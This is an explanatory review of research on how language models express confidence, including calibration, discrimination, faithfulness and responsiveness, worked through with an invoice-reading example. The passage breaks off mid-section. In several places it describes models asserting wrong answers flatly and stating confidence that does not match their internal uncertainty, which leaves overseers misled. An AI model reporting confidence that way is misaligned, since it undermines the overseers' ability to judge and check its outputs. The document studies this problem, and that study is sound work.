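# Expressed confidence in AI models and how it informs or misleads overseers

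## What expressed confidence is and who relies on it

An AI model's expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that its output states or implies. It can be a number ("90% confident"), a choice of words ("I think", "certainly") or a statement with no qualification. People who use language models, and other models that check those models' work, use expressed confidence to help judge which outputs to trust. Research on the subject is recent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted 53 papers on how language models put uncertainty into words, the earliest from 2022.

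Suppose a company uses a model to read scanned invoices and enter the amounts for payment. On one scan, a smudge covers a digit of the total, leaving $1,4_0. The missing digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. The page listing the individual charges would show which is right, but nobody scanned it. The model might write "The total is $1,480," "The total is probably $1,480, but one digit is smudged," or "$1,480 (60% confident)," or it might say that it cannot read the total. The clerk who approves the payment sees only the model's answer unless they open the scan.

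### The forms it takes

The percentage is an example of verbalized confidence, a level that the model states when asked, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers favour it because they can extract and score it easily. In the survey by Ulmer and colleagues, 61% of methods used numbers, and only 19% considered words of doubt that occur naturally in an answer. A number can look more exact than it is. People tend to take "60%" as a round figure but "62%" as the result of a measurement.

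Epistemic markers are words or phrases that signal certainty (strengtheners, such as "definitely") or doubt (hedges, such as "perhaps"). In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found 76 different strengtheners and 105 different hedges in the output of nine models. These markers have imprecise meanings. In the studies of human speakers and listeners that Ulmer and colleagues cite, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

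Readers take a flat assertion as confident even though it has no marker. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a series of hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants chose to rely on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. The sample is small, but participants saw no answers and knew little about the subject, so they had almost nothing except the wording to go on. The models also usually made flat assertions. When they were not instructed to show certainty, at most 5% of their answers contained any marker. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, accordingly count the absence of a hedge as a marker. A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues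 (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describes work that treats added detail, backstory and mentions of expertise as implicit markers. For example, "The total, in the box at the lower right, is $1,480.00" contains no strengthener but still sounds surer than "$1,480".

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one doesn't know the answer. It signals doubt but leaves out information. For example, if a model says only that it cannot read the total, the user doesn't learn that just two amounts are possible. Abstention can also be rare. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

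The same model can express different levels of confidence on the same questions depending on which of these forms it uses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three of the forms using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 450 short logic stories. In a typical story, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. Some versions rule out both other boxes. Others rule out only one, so the model should be unsure. In those unsure cases, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence ("is" rather than "might"), 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

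The last figure needs careful interpretation because only a score of 5 counted as certain, and the model gave its score without first writing an answer, so it is unclear what it was scoring. The result also comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model which hedges sensibly in words will also give sensible numbers.

### What lies behind the wording

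A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before, which here includes the scan. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The total is $1,4" and the model gives "80" a probability of 0.55, "30" a probability of 0.40, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. If the software picks "80", the clerk reads "$1,480" and cannot tell from the text that "30" had a probability of 0.40.

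That 0.55 is a token probability. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how a developer can request token probabilities. The interface returns the logarithm of each token's probability (about −0.60 for 0.55), along with the log probabilities of a few of the most likely alternatives at that position.

Token probability is one measure of intrinsic confidence, meaning how firmly the model holds an answer, judged by its internals or its behaviour instead of its words. Yang and colleagues point out that token probability reflects how plausible a text is given the training data, which may not match the chance that the claim is true. It also depends on phrasing, since probability is split between "$1,480" and "1480 dollars" even though they are the same answer.

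Repeated sampling gets around the phrasing problem. Because the software can pick tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers, and one can ask it ten times and see how far the answers agree. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define the confidence of a model in an answer as the share of further answers to the same question that do not contradict it:

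$$\text{confidence} = \frac{n - c}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of further answers and *c* is the number of them that contradict the original one. If six of the ten answers put the total at $1,480 and four at $1,430, the confidence in $1,480 is 0.6. A reply of "I think it's $1,480" counts among the six, since only a contradiction lowers the score. Liu and Cohan apply the same idea sentence by sentence and use a second language model to detect the contradictions.

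The methods differ in how many runs and how much access to the model they require. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a stated confidence level needs only the model's text from a single run. Sampling also needs only text, but takes one run per sample. Token probabilities come from a single run, if the provider releases them. Methods that read the model's internal activations require access to the model itself.

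Unlike these measurements, a stated "60%" is text that the model generates like any other, and nothing in that process forces it to match the token probability of "80" or the share of samples that agree.

Training also affects the wording. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who compares "The total is $1,480" with "The total is probably $1,480, but one digit is smudged" is judging tone as well as content. This training can therefore change how sure a model sounds without making it better at reading a smudged digit,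 and there is evidence that raters penalize hedging.

### Who the overseers are

An overseer is any person or system that judges a model's output and acts on that judgment. Ordinary users are the largest group. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports in-depth interviews with eight users, several of whom would use a confidence label to decide how much effort to put in. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself". They disagreed about what the label means. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct, others as the share of the response that was correct, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. Eight interviews cannot show how common each reading is, but the confusion is easy to understand because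 "85%" on an invoice summary could mean any of these things. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US users, people who verified answers mostly searched elsewhere or inspected sources, and relied less on confidence information from the AI.

Human raters are overseers too, and the preferences they give to train the reward model shape what later users see. Auditors examine systems on behalf of a company, a regulator or the public, and some have better tools. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes one that colours each token of a response by its probability, dark green for 0.8 and above and light green for 0.6 to 0.8, so that an auditor without mathematical training can spot where the model was close to guessing. The "80" on the invoice, at 0.55, would fall below both green ranges.

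The remaining overseers are AI models. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares model outputs, often with no correct answer to check them against. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that return a verdict of true or false and a confidence score from 0 to 100. There are then two expressed confidences, one in the answer under review and one in the verdict. The same can happen when AI agents work together, because one agent may take another's confidence score as evidence, as Lin and colleagues note.

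Most of these overseers see only text. A chat window normally shows no token probabilities, and developers who want them often cannot get them. According to Hsiao's list of commercial models up to March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward. OpenAI supplied them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but withheld them for o1 and GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their availability depends on the configuration, with at most five alternatives per position, down from twenty. These differences probably explain why two other papers from 2026 disagree about OpenAI. *LLM-FACETS* lists it among the providers that return token probabilities, while *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) lists it among those that do not. Anyone can still sample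 repeated answers, but a clerk with a few hundred invoices is unlikely to submit each one ten times.

### Two questions about the signal

When an overseer has only the text, it matters whether the model's expressed confidence carries information about the quality of its evidence, and whether the overseer relies on that confidence more or less than the information warrants.

A hypothetical example shows why the first one matters. Of 100 invoices, 90 are legible and the model reads them all correctly. Ten are smudged, and the model gets five right. If it states all 100 totals flatly, its assertions are right 95% of the time. A clerk who trusts them at exactly 95% has judged the model's accuracy correctly, but doesn't know which ten suppliers to phone. If the model instead hedges on the ten smudged totals and only on those, the clerk can catch all five errors with ten phone calls. The model's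 reading is no more accurate than before, but its wording now varies with the evidence. Researchers have several formal measures for this, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model that hedges on all 100 totals also gives the clerk no help in deciding which suppliers to phone.

The second question is how the clerk responds to the model's expressed confidence. Even if the model hedges on exactly the right invoices, a clerk in a hurry might approve them with the rest. Five wrong payments would then go out, as many as if the model had never hedged. If the model instead writes "The total is $1,480" for the smudged scan, a clerk used to the model's flat statements being right might be nearly certain of it, though the evidence supports only an even chance. A clerk can also overreact to a hedge by discarding the reading altogether, even when it had narrowed the total to two amounts.

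So overseers can ignore a justified hedge or believe an unjustified assertion. Finding out whether expressed confidence helps oversight takes two kinds of evidence, because comparing a model's hedges with its smudges shows only whether the hedges were in the right places, and an experiment on clerks shows only how clerks respond to them.

### Fluency and honesty

Expressed confidence is different from fluency, the smoothness and correctness of the prose, though the two are easy to confuse. Language models almost always write fluently, but Warren and colleagues caution that fluent text is not necessarily true. A model can be fluent and unsure, as in "The smudged digit leaves two possible totals, $1,430 and $1,480", or clumsy and very sure, as in "total 1480 definitely".

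Overconfidence is different from dishonesty. People guard against being misled by weighing how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim is. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this works less well with a language model, because users can assess the response but not the reasoning or intent behind it. As a result, overconfidence can resemble deception even when there is no intent to deceive.

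Yona and colleagues suggest a narrower test of honesty, which is whether the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence. If ten samples split six to four and the model writes "The total is $1,480", the wording fails the test, even if $1,480 is right. But suppose the model reads the smudge as an 8 every time, and all ten samples give $1,480. The flat assertion now matches the model's intrinsic confidence and passes the test, though it is still far more confident than the scan justifies. If the supplier in fact charged $1,430, Yona and colleagues would call the error an "honest mistake". Asking the model again would not help the clerk, because it would give the same answer. To find the error, the clerk would have to phone the supplier or get hold of the missing page.

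## Four ways stated confidence can be accurate or inaccurate

Researchers judge expressed confidence by four standards. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Faithfulness is how closely the confidence conveyed by the model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence. Responsiveness to evidence is the degree to which confidence falls when the input becomes less informative. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

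### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each read the totals on the same 100 invoices, and each gets 90 right. Model A states 90% confidence every time. Model B states 99% confidence on 85 totals and gets all of them right. It states 60% on the other 15 and gets only 5 right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers *n*:

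$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.85 × |1.00 − 0.99| + 0.15 × |0.33 − 0.60|, or about 0.05, so Model A is better calibrated.

The measure of discrimination is AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with ties counting as half:

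$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Model A gives the same confidence to both answers in every pair of one right and one wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0.50, the same as a coin flip. Model B has 90 right and 10 wrong answers, which make 900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 850 of them, and the two answers tie at 60% in the other 50. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (850 + 25) / 900, or about 0.97.

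A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 15 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 1 or 2, choosing at random |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.97 | all 10, checking the 60% totals |

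The Brier score prefers B because it combines the other two standards. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use a way of splitting it that comes from weather forecasting:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.09 for both models. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.09. Model B's poor calibration worsens its score by 0.011, but its resolution improves it by 0.057.

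Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall success rate, much as Model A's does. The researchers had also converted verbal labels such as "fairly confident" into calibrated probabilities, so the low ECE is not evidence that the models' own wording was calibrated.

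ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the same study, the ECE of a third signal, read from the models' internal activations, fell from 0.050 with 15 bins to 0.034 with 10. Putting all of Model B's answers in a single bin would lower its ECE from 0.05 to 0.03, because its slight underconfidence at 99% would partly offset its overconfidence at 60%.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to mix up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that every benchmark should report calibration. It opens with two models that are both right 90% of the time, and says that the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because it flags its errors. The paper credits this to calibration, but it is describing discrimination, since Model A is perfectly calibrated and flags nothing.

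Their better argument against AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If Model B stated 20% and 10% instead of 99% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.97, but anyone who took the numbers literally would throw away all 90 right answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the same property as an advantage, because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and AUROC still shows how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

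Which view is right depends on whether somebody can correct the scale. A company with a batch of invoices whose totals are known could work out that Model B is right 33% of the time when it states 60%, and 100% of the time when it states 99%, and relabel its scores accordingly. On similar invoices, B's ECE would then be close to 0 and its AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it states the same confidence for all its answers, right or wrong.

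### Faithfulness

ECE and AUROC both compare confidence with the truth. Faithfulness compares it with the model's intrinsic confidence instead. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response by the average gap between the two over its assertions *A*:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

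Here *n* is the number of assertions, and conf(*A*) is the intrinsic confidence found by repeated sampling. dec(*A*) is the assertion's decisiveness, the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates this. If 60% of the samples give $1,480, the flat statement "The total is $1,480" has a confidence of 0.6 and a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, "The total is probably $1,480" scores 0.9.

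A plain average of these scores flatters a model that is usually sure. If its intrinsic confidence averages 0.95, it can assert everything flatly and still score 0.95. The researchers therefore average the scores within each level of intrinsic confidence *v* first, and then give every level from 0 to 1 equal weight. The result is called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG):

$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{faithfulness} \mid \text{conf} = v\bigr]$$

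A model that never hedges has a faithfulness of *v* when its intrinsic confidence is *v*, which averages to 0.5 over confidence levels from 0 to 1. A model that chose at random between expressing complete certainty and complete doubt would also score 0.5. The baseline for wording that is independent of intrinsic confidence is therefore 0.5.

That baseline is too low, however. A model that sounded 50% sure of everything would also have wording independent of its confidence, yet it would score 0.75, because the gap between 0.5 and *v* averages 0.25. So a cMFG above 0.5 does not establish that a model hedges more when it is less confident. Showing that also requires the correlation between wording and confidence.

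*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports both a faithfulness score and the rank correlation between wording and intrinsic confidence. The score, cMFG\*, is a revised version that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. The original could penalize a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never fell below 0.6, because the bins below 0.6 were empty. With intrinsic confidence measured by repeated sampling, the paper's two main models averaged about 0.66 and 0.67 on the revised score, which looks moderately good. But the rank correlation averaged only 0.10 across all the models tested (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). It was 0.63 when intrinsic confidence was measured from token probabilities instead. A claim that a model is faithful therefore needs to state how intrinsic confidence was measured.

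A model can be perfectly faithful and still do poorly on both of the earlier standards. In the honest mistake case, a model reads a smudged digit as an 8 in every sample and states the total with 100% confidence. If it does this on many invoices and half of the digits are really 3s, its faithfulness is 1, but its ECE and AUROC are both 0.5.

Stated confidence can also be calibrated or help find errors without being faithful. Suppose Model A's samples agree completely on 80 invoices and split evenly on 20. Its constant 90% is still perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't match the intrinsic confidence on any invoice. Suppose Model B's samples agree completely on all 100 invoices, but it states 60% confidence on 15 of them only because those scans look messy. Those hedges are unfaithful, but the clerk can still find every error by checking the 15 hedged invoices.

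### Responsiveness to evidence

Now suppose the company's scanner develops a fault. Model A reads another 100 invoices, gets only 40 right, and still states 90% every time. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.50 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.49, while its AUROC stays at 0.50. The perfect ECE on clean scans meant that 90% matched Model A's accuracy on those 100 invoices, but overseers couldn't tell from it whether the model would lower its stated confidence on worse scans. Nor could they tell from Model B's AUROC of 0.97, also measured on clean scans, whether B would give a badly blurred scan 60% or 99%.

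To measure responsiveness, one changes only the quality of the input and compares the confidence on the same questions before and after:

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}} = \text{mean confidence}_{\text{clean}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{degraded}}$$

Model A's confidence did not change, while its accuracy fell by 50 points. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the video frames from 18 to 6 changed confidence by less than 6%. To tell whether such a small change shows overconfidence, one also has to look at accuracy, because six frames may be enough to answer many of the questions.

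Comparing confidence with accuracy also reveals the opposite fault, in which confidence falls but accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 invoice totals right on sharp scans and states 95% confidence. On slightly blurred scans it still gets 95 right but states 60%. It would pass a naive test of responsiveness because its confidence fell with the blur, even though the blur removed nothing the model needed. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.35, and the clerk phones suppliers about invoices that the model read correctly.

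Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, included a control for this. Using one small vision model and 176 images, Muhamath covered the object that each question asked about with a grey rectangle, in five steps from nothing to the whole object. Full covering cut accuracy by 28 percentage points. A rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image cut it by less than one point, so the loss came from the missing evidence and not from the grey patch as such. Muhamath then counted how often confidence *c* rose from one step to the next, when it should have fallen or stayed level:

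$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\mathbf{1}\bigl[c_{i,k+1} > c_{i,k}\bigr]$$

Confidence fell on average, but it rose in 44% of the steps, and 92% of the image series contained at least one rise. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 over the same answers, so it can separate right from wrong answers fairly well overall and still rise as the evidence for a particular answer disappears. The confidence here was a token probability, so the result may not apply to stated confidence.

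The violation rate is hard to interpret without the size of the changes in confidence. It was even higher, at 53%, with the rectangle in the harmless place, because confidence hardly moved and tiny fluctuations went up about as often as down.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee responsiveness either. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), the accuracy of small vision models fell to chance in thick fog, but the stated confidence of several models stayed high. It roughly matched their internal confidence, which also stayed high despite how little the models could see.

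### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

People can phrase the same request or answer in many ways. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three further tests based on this, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

The first, robustness, is whether confidence in an answer stays the same when one rewords the prompt. The researchers tried ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and subtracted the average standard deviation of the confidence scores from 1. Stability is the same calculation across answers that mean the same thing, such as "$1,480" and "1480 dollars". Sensitivity is whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. For each question they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest:

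$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{mean}\,\bigl|\Delta(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - \Delta(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\bigr|$$

where Δ is the average difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. A score of 0 means that confidence differs no more between "$1,480" and "$1,430" than between two ways of writing "$1,480".

In one of the paper's simulations, an artificial scorer used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, with a sensitivity of 0. One of the real methods behaved much the same way. It predicts from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before there is any answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure people and things. So a good AUROC can come entirely from telling hard questions from easy ones,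 which helps overseers decide which questions to check but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

The study compared ten methods of estimating confidence. On PopQA and a set of science questions, all ten scored at least 0.89 on robustness and stability, and none scored above 0.25 on sensitivity. Verbalized confidence scored 0.98 to 0.99 on robustness and 0.03 to 0.07 on sensitivity. Sensitivity was weakly related to AUROC, and no method was best on every measure.

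The high robustness is only partly reassuring, because a model that always states the same number also gets a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues found that 13,121 of 15,000 confidence scores from their small models were 90 or higher. They also asked for confidence in two other forms, and the answers barely agreed. When the models chose among five verbal labels, the rank correlation between the labels and the scores was 0.13. The models could also answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. They passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. A confidence score may thus stay the same when an instruction is reworded, yet disagree with the confidence a model expresses in another form.

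Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. The smudged digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, so "$1,430" and "$1,480" should both get 50% confidence. A perfect estimator would therefore have a sensitivity of 0 on that invoice. Comparing the most common answer with the least common makes such ties less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Which standard matters to whom

A clerk who can check only some of the invoices needs discrimination above all. Even with a decent AUROC, though, the clerk may have to check many invoices the model got right. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. They place most published AUROCs on factual questions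 between those two values, and recommend plotting the full trade-off between error rate and correct answers withheld instead of reporting a single score.

Calibration matters when somebody acts on the stated number. Suppose the company's software pays any total with a confidence above 50%. It would pay all of Model B's 60% totals, including the ten wrong ones. If B stated the correct 33%, the software would hold them all. Readers who take "85%" as a probability rely on calibration in the same way, as do AI agents that act on each other's scores. Calibration results can be hard to find, however. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the published reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other model releases.

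Xia and colleagues recommend measuring stability and sensitivity for AI judges and reward models, which compare several answers to one question. They consider ordinary calibration measures sufficient when prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue for faithfulness over calibration. Calibration describes a whole group of answers and, as Model A shows, can reveal little about any one of them. A faithful hedge indicates that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Faithfulness may also be easier to achieve than strong discrimination, because a model by definition has an intrinsic confidence to report but may contain no information that would reveal a particular answer to be wrong. And a model that hedges its doubtful answers can still give them, whereas one that has to avoid all errors must withhold them. The researchers acknowledge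 the objection that better methods might yet find a reliable internal signal of truth, but they doubt that one exists for every obscure fact.

This is a good argument for making faithfulness a goal of training, and developers and auditors can test for it by sampling. Faithfulness is less useful to the clerk, because even a perfectly faithful model's wording contains no more information than the clerk would get by submitting each invoice ten times. It only removes the need to do so.

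Responsiveness matters when inputs may be worse than those used in testing. Relabelling Model B's "60%" as 33% works only while new scans resemble the old ones. Before relying on either model's confidence, the company should blur some invoices whose totals it already knows and check whether the model's stated confidence falls as its errors increase.

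## What a model's stated confidence reflects

Before testing a model on blurred invoices, a company needs to know how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on clean ones. On ordinary questions with clean inputs, models usually state too much confidence, and only somewhat more for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers disagree about why. The number may be a weak estimate of whether the answer is right, or it may mainly reflect how ready the model is to stand by the answer.

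### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked models whether their own answers were correct and recorded the token probability of "yes". These probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. In the same year, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained a model to state its confidence as text.

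Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied models fine-tuned on human preferences. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, they showed that these models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it is still too high when the prompt simply asks for a number. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried many ways of asking for confidence, but the miscalibration persisted and scores clustered between 80 and 100. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) found a similar pattern when a model judged whether statements were true, with many scores between 70 and 90. Verdicts with a score above 50 were right 69% of the time, and those below 50 were right 52% of the time, which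 is close to chance.

### Recent models on ordinary questions

Some models still give nearly all their answers a confidence score at or near the maximum. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It stated close to the maximum confidence on 98% of them and got 57% right, with an AUROC of 0.55. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which was asked for a score from 0 to 100 on a set of hard science questions. It gave 296 valid scores, of which 292 were 100, and 60% of the answers were right.

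The leading models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which dates from July and so does not cover later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Confidence was also sometimes too low. On questions whose answers nobody could know, strong models stated 25%, the level that stood for "I don't know", even though their guesses were right far more often than that.

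*ConfidenceBench* concludes that larger models are better calibrated, but the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Model A, the invoice reader that always stated 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time, scored 0.09. If it had always stated 70% and been right 70% of the time, it would have been just as perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse score of 0.21. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from knowing more answers.

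Results also depend on the questions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. When asked for several guesses with a confidence for each, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.63, and Gemini had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.57. Using agreement among repeated samples as the confidence measure raised the AUROC to 0.75 for both models.

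Confidence scores that are too high are fairly easy to correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16–0.27. Relabelling the scores to match the models' accuracy on a separate set of questions cut the error to 0.005–0.032. Poor discrimination, meaning that the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, is harder to fix because relabelling can't improve it. In Kumaran's tests of four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50–0.68, compared with 0.62–0.80 for token probability.

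It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Yona and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, better at expressing their confidence. Kumaran found that the AUROC of Qwen 3 235B's stated confidence on SimpleQA was 0.54 with reasoning and 0.56 without. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions, it was 0.70 with reasoning and 0.65 without. Gani and colleagues measured how decisive the wording was within the reasoning itself. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 87% on a set of competition mathematics problems to 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions written by experts, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55.

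### Suggestibility and rival answers

One explanation for the high numbers is that when a model has little information about a claim, the claim's mere presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

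Their method, DINCO, uses this inconsistency to correct the score. It assumes that suggestion inflates the model's confidence in all the rival answers to a question by about the same factor. The probabilities of answers that exclude each other should add up to 1, so if the stated ones add up to more, their sum is an estimate of that factor. DINCO divides by it:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\,f(c)\bigr)}$$

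Here *f* is the confidence the model reports, *c*₀ is its answer, and each *c* is a rival answer the model invented. The weight *w*(*c*) discounts rivals that repeat one another or do not contradict the answer. With the two birth years, the corrected confidence is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. If the model also gave 60% to a third year, 1985, it would be 0.33. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree.

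To test the suggestibility account, Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up the confidence that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, assigned to rival answers for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, as the account predicts. But for many of those questions the total was close to 0, so the model did not assign high confidence to every claim it had little information about.

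On these questions, DINCO cut the ECE from 0.24 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88. The confidence here was the probability of "yes" when the model judged an answer, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work. Most overseers can't see that probability. With stated numbers only, DINCO roughly halved GPT-4.1's ECE on SimpleQA, to 0.16, but its AUROC was 0.61, slightly below that of the ordinary stated scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.70, but most of that gain came from the sampling half of the method, since the corrected confidence alone reached only 0.60. For an overseer who sees only text, then, comparing rival answers mostly makes the stated confidence less inflated and does little to show which answers are wrong.

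### Predicting the model's own decisions

Kumaran asks whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. The study's design comes from experiments in which a rat chooses left or right based on a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. The rat's willingness to wait indicates its confidence in the choice.

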